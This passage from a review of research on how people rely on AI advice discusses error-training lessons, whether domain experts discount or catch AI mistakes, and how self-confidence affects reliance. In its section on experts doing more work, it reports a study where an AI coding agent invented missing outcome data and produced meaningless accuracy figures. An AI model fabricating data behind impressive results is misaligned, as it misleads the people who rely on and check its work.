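Graduate training in computer science also indicates familiarity with AI more than domain expertise here, since most of the task covered other subjects, from marketing to anatomy. People who know how language models work may have gained less because they already knew that such models struggled with arithmetic, or because they started with higher scores and had less room to improve.

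The participants were unusual, too. The researchers first ran a pilot with six crowd workers, some of whom gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. After rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two responses out of six. They then recruited from their own network, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends. People doing a favour for a colleague probably pay attention to the lessons, so the study provides little evidence about people who would ignore them.

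There was no group that marked the questions twice without a lesson in between, so some of the gain could come from seeing the questions again. The pattern across subjects suggests that the lessons did have an effect:

| Subject of the question | Correct before the lessons | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| global facts | 13% | 87% |
| sociology | 33% | 67% |
| elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
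| high school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lessons had mentioned all but one of the subjects that improved and none of those that got worse. Stringham and colleagues think participants mistakenly applied lessons to the subjects that got worse. One lesson was that the AI did well on sociology, and participants may have stretched it to cover moral scenarios. They predicted that the AI would fail on 16 of the moral scenario questions before the lessons and on 3 afterwards. They also seem to have applied a lesson about calculations to statistics and machine learning. Each figure rests on few answers, but it is striking that machine learning got so much worse in a sample recruited from doctoral students in language processing and their friends. If the students misapplied the lesson too, expertise did not protect them, but the published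 results do not break down each subject by participants' background.

The test also included questions that matched none of the lessons, where participants were supposed to notice that no lesson applied. Correct responses rose from 0% to 63%. Nobody could have answered this way before hearing the lessons, so if these questions count towards the overall score, they exaggerate the gain.

Stringham and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that final accuracy can understate what teaching achieved, because a person can know the AI is likely to be wrong and still need its answer, like the weak novice in the worked example. The argument is sound as a point about what people know, but their measure does not show whether people rely on the AI. Participants only predicted whether they would use it, with nothing at stake and without seeing its answer.

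The 2023 and 2025 experiments used the same lessons, and the 2025 researchers reused exam questions from the earlier one. Crowd workers' final accuracy did not change, while the acquaintances' predictions improved substantially. This is consistent with people learning an error rule without acting on it, although the two samples differ in too many ways to prove it. Different people could therefore gain most on each measure. Those who knew least about the AI may learn the most about it, but to make better decisions, people must be able to answer the question themselves after rejecting the AI's advice. Stringham and colleagues call it an open challenge to help users who recognise that they should not use the AI but cannot do the task alone.

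### Watching an AI fail

Most users learn about an AI's errors by seeing them rather than through lessons. In the experiment reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 adults in the United States watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and guessed each time whether it would succeed. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. The researchers presented the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty so that people could notice the pattern, but did not describe it to them. The results therefore concern errors that participants saw, which is not quite the same as being taught where the AI errs.

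The researchers measured reliance by asking participants how much they would pay to use the tool on each new diagram. Participants knew they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The procedure sets the price at random and lets people use the tool only if they bid at least that much, so their best strategy is to bid what they think using it is worth.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, a try would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell much less than the tool's record did. (They also had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, and may have doubted their own ability to do so.)

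Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, since a tool that fails at easy things seems less predictable. Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI, so attitudes again did not match reliance. The bids are averaged over all the new diagrams, simple and complex, so they do not show whether people who had seen the tool fail on complex diagrams bid less for complex ones in particular, which is what using an error region would mean.

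An exploratory analysis found one difference between people, based on how often they said they read or watched anything about AI. Among those who rarely or never did, people who saw five errors bid less if the errors were on simple diagrams than if they were on complex ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no significant difference. After five errors on simple diagrams, those who rarely or never saw AI content also bid 9 cents less than everyone else. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people with weaker expectations of AI react more to errors that seem strange.

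The researchers corrected for the 63 comparisons, but the result still looks more certain than it should. The standard error of the 9-cent gap is about 1 cent, the same as for comparisons between people who saw one error and people who saw three. Those comparisons involve nearly 400 people, whereas only about 100 saw five errors on simple diagrams, so the gap's standard error should be at least twice as large. The researchers may have treated each person's several bids as if they came from different people. They also tested the effect of diagram difficulty separately at each level of AI exposure, which does not establish that the effect differed between levels.

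Even if the difference is real, it may not be a gain. The tool still succeeded half the time, so a try was worth 25 cents, and the average bid after five errors was already below that. People who bid 9 cents less than the others may have learned to avoid the tool in general, without learning which diagrams to avoid it on.

### What the researchers recorded about their participants

| Experiment | How participants learned of the errors | Outcome | Traits recorded | Reported difference between people |
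|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2021 | nine practice questions, own written rules | answers and use of the AI's button | knowledge of machine learning, use of Wikipedia | none by these traits |
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2023 | practice with written descriptions | answers and use of the AI's button | knowledge of AI, age, gender | none by these traits |
| Stringham and colleagues | the 2023 lessons | predictions of the AI's errors | graduate computer science training | gain of 0.20 without it, 0.11 with it |
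| Anthis and colleagues | watching ten attempts | bids to use the AI | use of AI, exposure to AI content, expectations of AI, demographics | bids 9 cents lower among people with little exposure, in one condition |

None of the four papers reports in its main results whether people with more domain expertise, more self-confidence or a higher need for cognition responded differently to the AI's errors. The two differences they report concern familiarity with AI and suggest that people who know less about AI respond more. In one experiment, the lessons improved these people's predictions of the AI's errors more than other people's. In the other, they bid less for the AI than people who knew more about AI.

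Familiarity with AI and domain expertise don't always go together. Marta might have handled insurance claims for twenty years and never read an article about AI, while Owen might follow AI closely and be new to insurance. A lesson might teach Marta more because she knew less about AI, and her knowledge of burst pipes might let her act on it. Researchers who recorded only computer science training would then attribute her gain to the wrong trait. Stringham and colleagues warn that some ways of teaching could favour users with certain backgrounds, so it is important to know which background is responsible.

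In the traffic-light experiment, only the participants without lessons also judged photographs with no AI, so the experiment did not measure the skill of those who took the lessons. The researchers could have measured it without much difficulty by having the lesson group judge one more set of photographs with no AI and rate their confidence in each judgement. They could then have tested whether the lessons did more for skilled people, for people who knew how skilled they were, or for neither.

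## Do domain experts discount AI advice, and do they catch its errors?

Suppose Marta has handled claims for twenty years, Owen started last month, and Marta follows the insurer's system less often than Owen does. She may be discounting its advice, which means giving it less weight whether it is right or wrong. She will then reject more of its wrong recommendations than Owen, but also more of its right ones. Or she may be better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and then she will accept fewer wrong ones and reject fewer right ones. The difference matters for a taught error rule, because someone who discounts everything will reject advice in the error region without using the rule.

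The belief that experts discount AI advice comes from research on algorithms in general. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, describe early studies in which people preferred human decisions even when an algorithm's were better, and later ones in which non-experts preferred the algorithm's decisions but experts did not. These preferences don't show how often each group makes mistakes. Several newer studies compare how often experts and novices reject correct advice and accept wrong advice, and their results are mixed.

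### Tutors who followed less advice of either kind

The clearest case of discounting comes from *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited online. Participants first completed a short module on effective praise, which acknowledges something specific and credits effort rather than talent. They then judged whether tutors' messages to students who had just solved a maths problem met these criteria. They judged 20 messages without advice and 20 in each of four conditions with advice from the language model GPT-4, the simplest of which showed only the AI's verdict. The researchers chose the messages so that the AI was right on 16 of every 20.

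| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers where the AI was right, working alone | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was right, with its verdict | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong, working alone | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong, with its verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Overall accuracy, working alone | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Overall accuracy, with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |

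Because there were only two possible answers, a wrong answer meant that the person had rejected the AI's advice if it was right, or accepted it if it was wrong. By this measure, tutors rejected right advice more often than lay people (20.6% against 13.4%, p = 0.023) and accepted wrong advice less often (66.0% against 75.5%, p = 0.034).

Signal detection theory can help check whether tutors noticed the AI's mistakes, because it measures a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from their general readiness to follow advice. Its measure, d′, converts the share of right advice a person follows and the share of wrong advice they follow to positions on a normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first. Someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. Tutors followed 79.4% of the right verdicts and 66.0% of the wrong ones, which gives 0.82 −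 0.41 = 0.41. Lay people followed 86.6% and 75.5%, which gives 1.11 − 0.69 = 0.42. This rough calculation from group averages suggests that the tutors were less willing than lay people to follow advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

Discounting the AI's advice made the tutors less accurate because the AI was usually right. They were 7.2 points less accurate than the lay group on the 80% of messages where the AI was right and 9.5 points more accurate on the 20% where it was wrong, which put them 3.9 points behind overall. If these rates stayed the same, the tutors would do better than the lay group once the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. In the insurer's error region, where the system is right on 40% of claims, people who behaved like the tutors would be right about 52% of the time and people who behaved like the lay group about 49%. A researcher who tested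 only claims from that region could easily conclude that the tutors had learned the error rule better, when they would have done the same without hearing it.

It is less certain that the verdicts influenced tutors less than lay people. Before seeing any advice, tutors made slightly more mistakes than lay people on the messages the AI got right. Seeing the verdict cut those mistakes by 4.5 points among tutors and 8.9 among lay people, and raised mistakes on the messages the AI got wrong by 14.4 and 21.9 points respectively. These differences between the groups, about 4 and 7.5 points, have standard errors of about 4 and 6 if the averages are treated as independent. Chen and colleagues' interaction test, on overall accuracy with and without AI, gave p = 0.34.

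The tutors are also unusual experts. They had professional training and experience, but they were no more accurate than the lay group when working alone. Their average age was 22, compared with 39 for the lay group.

### Doctors who resisted more bad advice and no less good advice

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) suggests that some experts can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

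| Experience of the reader | Correct category, higher figure | Correct category, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez does not say which readings the higher figures come from, but it is probably the ones with correct suggestions, since the design he describes has no readings without a suggestion. If so, very experienced readers were right slightly more often than the others when the suggestion was right, so they show no sign of discounting. They also got more than twice as many right as inexperienced readers when the suggestion was wrong.

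They still got more than half of those images wrong. There were also no unaided readings of the same 12 images, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the groups comes from resisting bad advice and how much from being better at reading difficult images. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that nothing was at stake for the patients, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often this would happen in a clinic.

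Unlike the mammography experiment, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) included readings made without AI. In Sweden, 259 medical students and primary care doctors looked at 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and classified each ear as having an acute infection, having fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection, or being normal. They then saw the same photographs in a new order with invented AI probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

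Across the whole sample, when people's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 174 times and kept the right one 148 times. The researchers report this as an "automation bias" of 1.2 (174 divided by 148). A ratio of 1.2 means that people gave up 1.2 of every 2.2 right answers, or about 55%. The last two columns below convert each group's ratios in the same way.

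| Clinical experience | Accuracy before and after right advice | Accuracy before and after wrong advice | Still wrong after right advice | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical students (73) | 69%, then 83% | 35%, then 17% | 52% | 58% |
| up to 5 years (78) | 64%, then 81% | 40%, then 24% | 50% | 55% |
| 6 to 10 years (74) | 67%, then 83% | 42%, then 27% | 43% | 52% |
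| 11 years or more (34) | 71%, then 87% | 56%, then 36% | 40% | 47% |

The most experienced doctors were less likely than students to give up a right answer because of bad AI advice, and less likely to stay wrong when the AI offered the right diagnosis. This contradicts the simple view that experts discount AI advice, because discounting it should make them stick with wrong answers more often than novices do.

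The study's evidence that experienced doctors accept good advice more readily is stronger than its evidence that they catch more errors. Students and the most experienced doctors differ by about 12 points in how often they stayed wrong after right advice, with a standard error of about 4. They differ by about 11 points in how often they gave up a right answer after wrong advice, but the standard error is about 9 because only three photographs came with wrong advice. Both standard errors are somewhat too small, since they were calculated as if each reading came from a different person.

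Hedman and colleagues write that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced group. But that group's ratio of 0.9, though below 1, means that these doctors gave up nearly half of the right answers they started with. Their accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 points, more than in any other group, because they had more right answers to lose. Some of this is people changing their minds regardless of the AI's advice, since participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 9% of the time even when the AI agreed with the right answer.

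Another experiment in Sánchez's review concerns cancers that an AI failed to flag. Ten professional breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The experiment had no novices for comparison, but the professionals did not make up for the AI's omissions.

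### Very few wrong suggestions

The autism study by Leroy and colleagues appears to have the most dramatic result. Clinicians and medical trainees each reviewed the records of four real children, two of them with software that underlines behaviour relevant to autism and suggests a diagnosis. Trainees were right in 68.75% of cases when the software was right and in 0% when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right in 56.25% and 66.67% of cases, respectively. An interaction test gave p = 0.031.

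The percentages come from very small numbers. Trainees and trained clinicians made 42 decisions with the software switched on, and 24 were correct. Only one set of whole numbers fits all four rates: trainees were right in 11 of 16 decisions when the software was right and 0 of 4 when it was wrong, and trained clinicians were right in 9 of 16 and 4 of 6. The trainees' fall from 69% to zero therefore depends on four decisions. If the two groups were equally able to resist a wrong suggestion, a split as lopsided as 0 of 4 against 4 of 6 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Trained clinicians were also right less often than trainees when the software was right, as the tutors were, but the difference is two decisions out of 16. All ten wrong suggestions came from two children's records, so a single misleading record could have produced much of the pattern.

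Leroy and colleagues cite an earlier finding consistent with theirs. In that study, certified training and experience as a physician significantly reduced agreement with incorrect AI recommendations but did not eliminate the bias.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave experts more chances to catch mistakes. They chose an AI that had done well in laboratory tests but poorly on images from a real hospital, where it was right on 12 of 21 examinations. In the study, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They gave an answer, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. They could change their answer after seeing each one.

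The AI's feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students read examinations that contained an abnormality. Wrong advice helped neither students nor qualified radiographers. Each participant saw three of the 21 examinations, and so between one and two wrong AI diagnoses on average, which is too few to say how often any one radiographer catches errors.

### Quiz players and a misleading pair of percentages

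Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players competed in nine teams. Each team chose two AI teammates for each game from a pool of 16. On one type of question, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI's answers 59.4%, and the final answers 81.7%.

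Gor and colleagues conclude that players relied too little on the AI rather than too much. When a team was wrong and an AI had the right answer, the team did not adopt it in 3.9% of 998 cases. When a team was right, it switched to a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of 666 cases. The two percentages are not comparable, because in most of the 666 cases at least one AI had given the same right answer as the team, so the team was unlikely to be misled.

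| | At least one AI agreed with the team | Neither AI agreed with the team |
|---|---|---|
| Team wrong, failed to take up a right answer | 64.5% of 31 cases | 2.0% of 967 cases |
| Team right, switched to a wrong answer | 0.5% of 604 cases | 12.9% of 62 cases |

When neither AI agreed with them, teams abandoned their own correct answers much more often than they failed to adopt an AI's correct answer. About half of the missed opportunities came from the 31 cases where one AI repeated the team's mistake. The 12.9% is based on only 62 cases, so the true rate could be a good deal lower or higher, but these results give little evidence that the players discounted AI advice.

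The teams had good reason to accept the AI's advice, because the questions were written to be hard and teams were unsure of their answer in 820 of the 998 cases. Unsure teams missed 1.1% of their opportunities and confident ones 16.9%, as expected if people compare their own chances of being right with the AI's. Skill may have had a similar effect. Gor and colleagues observed that strong teams tended to rely on the AI too little and weak teams too much, while middling teams had the best balance, but nine teams are too few to establish a trend. No lay people took part, so the study cannot show whether experts differ from novices.

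It does offer a clue about how experts catch errors, since teams chose better when they relied on their knowledge of the subject than when they relied on the AIs' confidence scores. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted why teams chose as they did when they revised an answer. When teams were not simply adopting an answer that both AIs shared, they drew on their own knowledge about three times in four, and were right in 91% of those cases. They went by the AIs' confidence scores only about 11 times, and were right 55% of the time. These figures cover only cases in which at least one of the available answers was right.

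### Why would an expert reject good advice?

Across these studies, tutors are the only domain experts who clearly discount AI advice. People who merely rate themselves as skilled also discount it. For example, self-described financial experts in the abstention experiment switched to the AI's recommendation about half as often as other participants. Three explanations are plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

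Experts who are more accurate than an AI are right to rely on themselves, but the tutors were less accurate. Alone, they were right about 70% of the time and the AI was right 80% of the time, so on average they would have gained by following it. On the messages that the AI got wrong, they did no better alone than lay people. If they discounted its advice because they believed they were more accurate than the AI, the cause was a mistaken belief, not their skill. Chen and colleagues did not measure confidence, though they suggest that the tutors may have felt sure of their own expertise.

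Skill better explains how the doctors responded. Those with at least 11 years of experience were the most accurate without help (69%, against 61% for those with up to five years). They were also the least likely to stay wrong after correct advice and the least likely to abandon a correct answer after wrong advice. Greater knowledge should have both effects, because it helps a person recognise good advice as well as bad. These doctors were still less accurate than the AI, which was right 86% of the time, so accepting most of its advice was sensible. Greater skill should therefore help experts catch errors, but it is a poor explanation of why any of them reject good advice.

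**Experts may be protecting their professional identity.** Judging praise is part of a tutor's job, and a tutor who defers to a machine may feel that she is giving up some of that job. A lay person has nothing comparable to lose. This would explain why the tutors rejected advice more often than novices did without being any better at the task. But overconfidence would explain it just as well, and no experiment here measured how participants saw their profession.

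Some results count against the idea that experts discount AI advice because it threatens their identity. If this were a general cause, doctors with the longest careers should resist most, but in the ear-infection study they resisted good advice least. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, whereas physicians who felt threatened by machines in particular should have resisted the AI's version more. This does not rule out identity as a cause, because the experiment's result concerns only wrong advice and physicians might feel equally threatened by a colleague.

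Identity could also matter more when other people are watching. The Swedish doctors answered anonymously about an invented child. A doctor who overrules an AI in front of a patient, or accepts its diagnosis in front of a colleague, has to consider their reputation and perhaps their legal liability. Sánchez points out that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a right one. To test the identity explanation, a researcher would have to vary whether the advice concerns the expert's own specialty, or whether colleagues can see the decision, while keeping the expert's skill and confidence the same.

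**Experts do more work than novices to weigh advice** because they can see more things that might be wrong with a suggestion and have more to check. If time is short, an expert may fall back on her own answer or leave the task unfinished, while a novice accepts the suggestion.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using an AI agent that writes and runs code. The data did not record who had left. The agent tended to invent that information from the same measurements it then used to make predictions, so the resulting high accuracy figures were meaningless. Of the 15 participants whose work included a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

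The eight participants with more data-science expertise broke the problem down and examined the agent's assumptions more often than the 12 novices did. On questions about what they had built, they scored 51% on average, against 22% for the novices. Two of the eight noticed that the model's reasoning was circular, and none of the novices did. But only two of the eight delivered a complete working analysis with example results, compared with six of the novices. One data scientist scored 100% on understanding but finished only an eighth of the required work.

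Expertise made scrutiny possible but did not guarantee it. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, and one of them had handed the whole job to the agent and run out of time before reviewing the result. The sample is small, and participants rated their own expertise. Still, scrutiny was distinct from distrust in this study, because people who rated themselves more expert tended to trust the AI more (a correlation of 0.51), and seven of the eight experts were in the trusting group. Part of that correlation may exist because the expertise score included how often people used AI for data science.

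The tutors do not seem to have laboured over the advice. With only the AI's verdict on the screen, they took 5.9 seconds per message and lay people took 6.9, which was not a significant difference. Longer explanations took 10 to 12 seconds per message and might have given the tutors more to check. But when Chen and colleagues showed a written explanation alone, the gap between tutors and lay people in rejecting correct advice narrowed and was no longer significant (15.6% against 11.5%). When they highlighted phrases in the message instead, the gap widened to 20.2% against 9.9%. If extra effort caused the discounting, both additions should have widened the gap. The narrowing probably had more to do with written explanations making everyone readier to agree, with wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

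The labour explanation seems to fit long, open-ended work better than quick judgements. Sánchez suggests this is because a radiologist can check a highlighted spot on a mammogram by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. He describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases and half the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that the physicians gained so little because they prompted the model poorly, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions.

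Skilled people gain more from checking, so an expert who finishes less may be making a reasonable choice. An employer who needed the attrition model by the end of the half hour would disagree, at least until someone used the model and found errors that checking would have caught.

### What had anyone told the experts?

| Study | What participants knew about the AI's errors |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (tutors) | no lesson on them, and the AI was always right on the first five messages |
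| Dratsch and colleagues (mammograms) | no lesson on them, and the AI was always right on the first 10 images |
| Hedman and colleagues (ear infections) | nothing about the AI's properties |
| Leroy and colleagues (autism) | nothing about when the software was right |
| Rainey and colleagues (X-rays) | the AI's percentage confidence, with no lesson on its weak performance |
| Gor and colleagues (quiz players) | what they observed over several rounds |
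| Ma and colleagues (data analysis) | that the data lacked the outcome to predict, but not how the agent would mishandle this |

None of these studies taught participants an error rule, and in two of them the researchers deliberately hid the AI's weaknesses at the start, which is close to the opposite of error training. The studies therefore give only weak support to the claim that experts ignore what they are taught about an AI's errors, because that claim is inferred from how experts treat advice in general. Tutors who discount all advice might ignore an error rule, or they might welcome it as a reason to keep discounting. Doctors who already recognise good advice might use a rule well or hardly need one.

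Sánchez's review includes one experiment on people with some preparation. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of them, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The training did not fully protect them, but there was no untrained group, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped, if at all. General AI literacy also differs from knowing that a system fails on one describable kind of case.

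The data analysts received the most specific warning. Their written instructions said that the data did not record who had left, and they needed to know this to catch the agent's mistake. Afterwards, three of the eight experts (38%) and five of the 12 novices (42%) could not say whether the data contained that information. Expertise therefore did little to help people remember the warning, although it may have helped a few of them see what it implied.

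The quiz players came closest to using an error region, and they found it for themselves. Gor and colleagues write in one passage that players initially knew nothing about their AI teammates, and in another that they received information about model types and skill levels. Either way, players saw which AIs answered correctly as the rounds went on. On another type of question, AI teammates could answer without asking, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Players could mute an AI for the rest of the game, and they did so up to 30% more often on topics where the AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, while letting them answer on literature and military history.

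The teams were more selective than the tutors. Eight of the nine scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving the AIs on, and these eight captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every question and answer in advance. However, in 73% of cases they muted an AI later than was ideal, often after it had already lost them points. They might have muted sooner if a trainer had told them at the start which topics the AIs got wrong. The one team that lost points by muting was a strong one that muted its AIs too aggressively, and it could not have known when to leave them on from a list of weak topics alone.

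## Does a person's self-confidence decide whether they use AI advice well, and can it be corrected?

The tutors who rejected good advice may have been too sure of their own judgement, but Chen and colleagues did not ask how confident they were. Other researchers have measured both self-confidence and use of AI advice, and a few have tried to correct people's self-confidence. None taught an error rule, so their findings concern AI advice in general. The worked example suggests these findings are also relevant to error training.

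### Does self-confidence matter more than confidence in the AI?

Takayanagi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Leah Chong and colleagues, *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, for the view that self-confidence is pivotal in whether people adopt AI advice. A stronger version holds that self-confidence matters more than confidence in the AI.

Their own share-price experiment seems to support the stronger version. People switched to the AI's prediction 19 points more often when their confidence in their first answer was below the median than when it was above it. Telling them the AI was 80% accurate instead of 51% raised switching by only 9 points.

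However, the two gaps are hard to compare. The researchers chose the stated accuracy at random, so the 9 points are an effect of what they told people. They didn't assign self-confidence, so the 19 points could partly reflect something else, such as a habit of deferring that goes with doubting oneself. Participants may also have doubted the stated accuracy, in which case it changed their confidence in the AI less than the figures suggest. Confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI can also change together, as they did when Colombatto and colleagues showed people a plan written by a language model.

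Self-confidence affected how often people followed the AI, but it did little to help them follow it at the right times:

| Confidence in own first answer | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| above the median | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| below the median | 41.2% | 43.2% |

People who doubted their answer accepted wrong advice about as often as right advice. This may be because few people could tell from a 50-word summary which way a share price would move over three days.

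### People who overrated their scores

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are poor at a task to overestimate how well they do it. They gave 249 crowd workers logic questions. In one, a physician argues that his country has fewer ulcers than two others because doctors there prescribe less ulcer medicine, and participants choose which of four statements most strengthens the argument. Participants answered each question alone, saw an AI's answer and answered again. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each of two sets. After each set, participants estimated how many of their six final answers were right.

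The researchers compared each person's estimate with their score on the first set:

| First set of questions | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Took the AI's right answer after a wrong one of their own | 65% | 58% | 27% |
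| Kept their own right answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

He and colleagues concluded that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI advice, which lowers their accuracy. The last row doesn't fit this account, because overestimators should then be the best at keeping a right answer, and they were the worst.

Another possible explanation is that under-reliance caused the overestimation, because the researchers grouped people by comparing their estimated scores with their actual scores. Suppose two people each estimate that they got four questions right. One follows the AI's good advice and scores five, so she counts as an underestimator. The other ignores it and scores three, so he counts as an overestimator. They were equally confident and differed only in their reliance on the AI. Because the AI was right two times in three, people who followed it less tended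 to score lower, which made them more likely to be classed as overestimators.

The estimates also covered final answers, including those people had taken from the AI. Someone could expect a high score because she trusted the AI, which is almost the opposite of trusting herself. A study by Schaffer and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, avoids both problems. Players of a decision game who called themselves very familiar with its subject reported more trust in an intelligent assistant than other players did, but relied on it less.

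### What the tutorial changed

Between the two sets of questions, about half the participants took a tutorial of four more questions, and the AI was right on two of them. After giving their final answer to each, participants saw the correct answer next to their own and the AI's. Those who were wrong also read why the correct option was right and why theirs was not. The other participants answered the same four questions without feedback.

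The tutorial showed people their own mistakes and let them see that the AI made mistakes too. It did not tell them what kind of question the AI tended to get wrong.

| Participants who took the tutorial | Overestimators (50), before and after | Underestimators (37), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 46%, then 51% | 73%, then 55% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31%, then 36% | 47%, then 48% |
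| Took the AI's right answer after a wrong one of their own | 24%, then 36% | 68%, then 45% |
| Kept their own right answer against wrong advice | 29%, then 52% | 72%, then 30% |

The overestimators improved on every measure, but no improvement met the researchers' significance threshold of p < 0.0125, which they had lowered because they were testing several hypotheses. The underestimators became much less accurate. The average error in people's estimates of their own scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

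He and colleagues suggest two reasons why the tutorial harmed underestimators. Some may have learned that they did better than they had thought, seen the AI make mistakes, and concluded that they were better than it. Others may have lost faith in the AI after seeing it fail, which is known as algorithm aversion. If either explanation were right, underestimators would have followed the AI less, but they switched to its answer as often as before. Participants' average trust in the AI did not change either.

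A simpler explanation is regression to the mean. People who scored much higher than they expected on the first six questions were probably a little lucky, and people who scored much lower were probably unlucky. Both groups' scores would move towards the average on the next six questions even without any teaching. They ended up at 55% and 51%, not far from the 57% that all participants averaged over the two sets. Regression would also shrink the error in their estimates, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right.

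The participants who took no tutorial could have settled this, but the published before-and-after comparison leaves them out. The researchers did compare everyone's accuracy on the second set, and found no significant effect of the tutorial (p = 0.12). They think its benefit to overestimators and its harm to underestimators cancelled out, but a tutorial that did nothing for either group would have produced the same result.

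The researchers also report that the more an overestimator's self-assessment fell, the more their accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.77. Most of this correlation could come from how self-assessment is calculated. It is the estimate minus the score, so a rise in score lowers self-assessment automatically. If the change in a person's estimate (E) and the change in their score (S) are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the correlation between E − S and S is −1/√2, or about −0.71, even if correcting people's self-assessment does nothing for their accuracy.

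### Confidence in each answer

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer before they saw any advice, so the AI could not influence the rating. Participants read eight facts about a person, such as occupation and weekly working hours, and judged whether the person earned more than \$50,000 a year. They rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, because anyone less than 50% sure of one of the two options should choose the other.

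The researchers sorted answers into four combinations of confidence and correctness. When the AI disagrees on a question with two options, either the person or the AI must be right, so each combination carries a different risk:

| First answer | Confidence | How well confidence fits the answer | Likely response to the AI's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | high | matched | keeps the right answer |
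| right | low | underconfident | accepts wrong advice |
| wrong | high | overconfident | rejects right advice |
| wrong | low | matched | accepts right advice |

In the first of three experiments, 94 people judged 20 cases with an AI's help but without any correction of their confidence. When they disagreed with the AI, they made more final errors if their confidence did not match the correctness of their first answer. This fits the idea that people act on their confidence.

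The researchers scored each person by expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose Owen gives ten answers at 60% confidence and gets six right, then gives ten at 90% and gets seven right. The gaps are 0 and 20 points, so his error is 10 points. The score does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

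People with larger calibration errors under-relied on the AI more (correlation 0.40) and also over-relied on it more (0.34). Skill might explain some of this. The researchers scored reliance on the final answer alone, so less skilled people would look worse on both measures. They would also have larger calibration errors if they did not lower their confidence to match their accuracy.

### Three ways to correct it

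The second experiment tested three methods on 241 people working without AI.

| Method | What people did | Effect compared with no correction |
|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | before rating confidence, named facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason for being wrong | better accuracy and calibration, but more mental effort |
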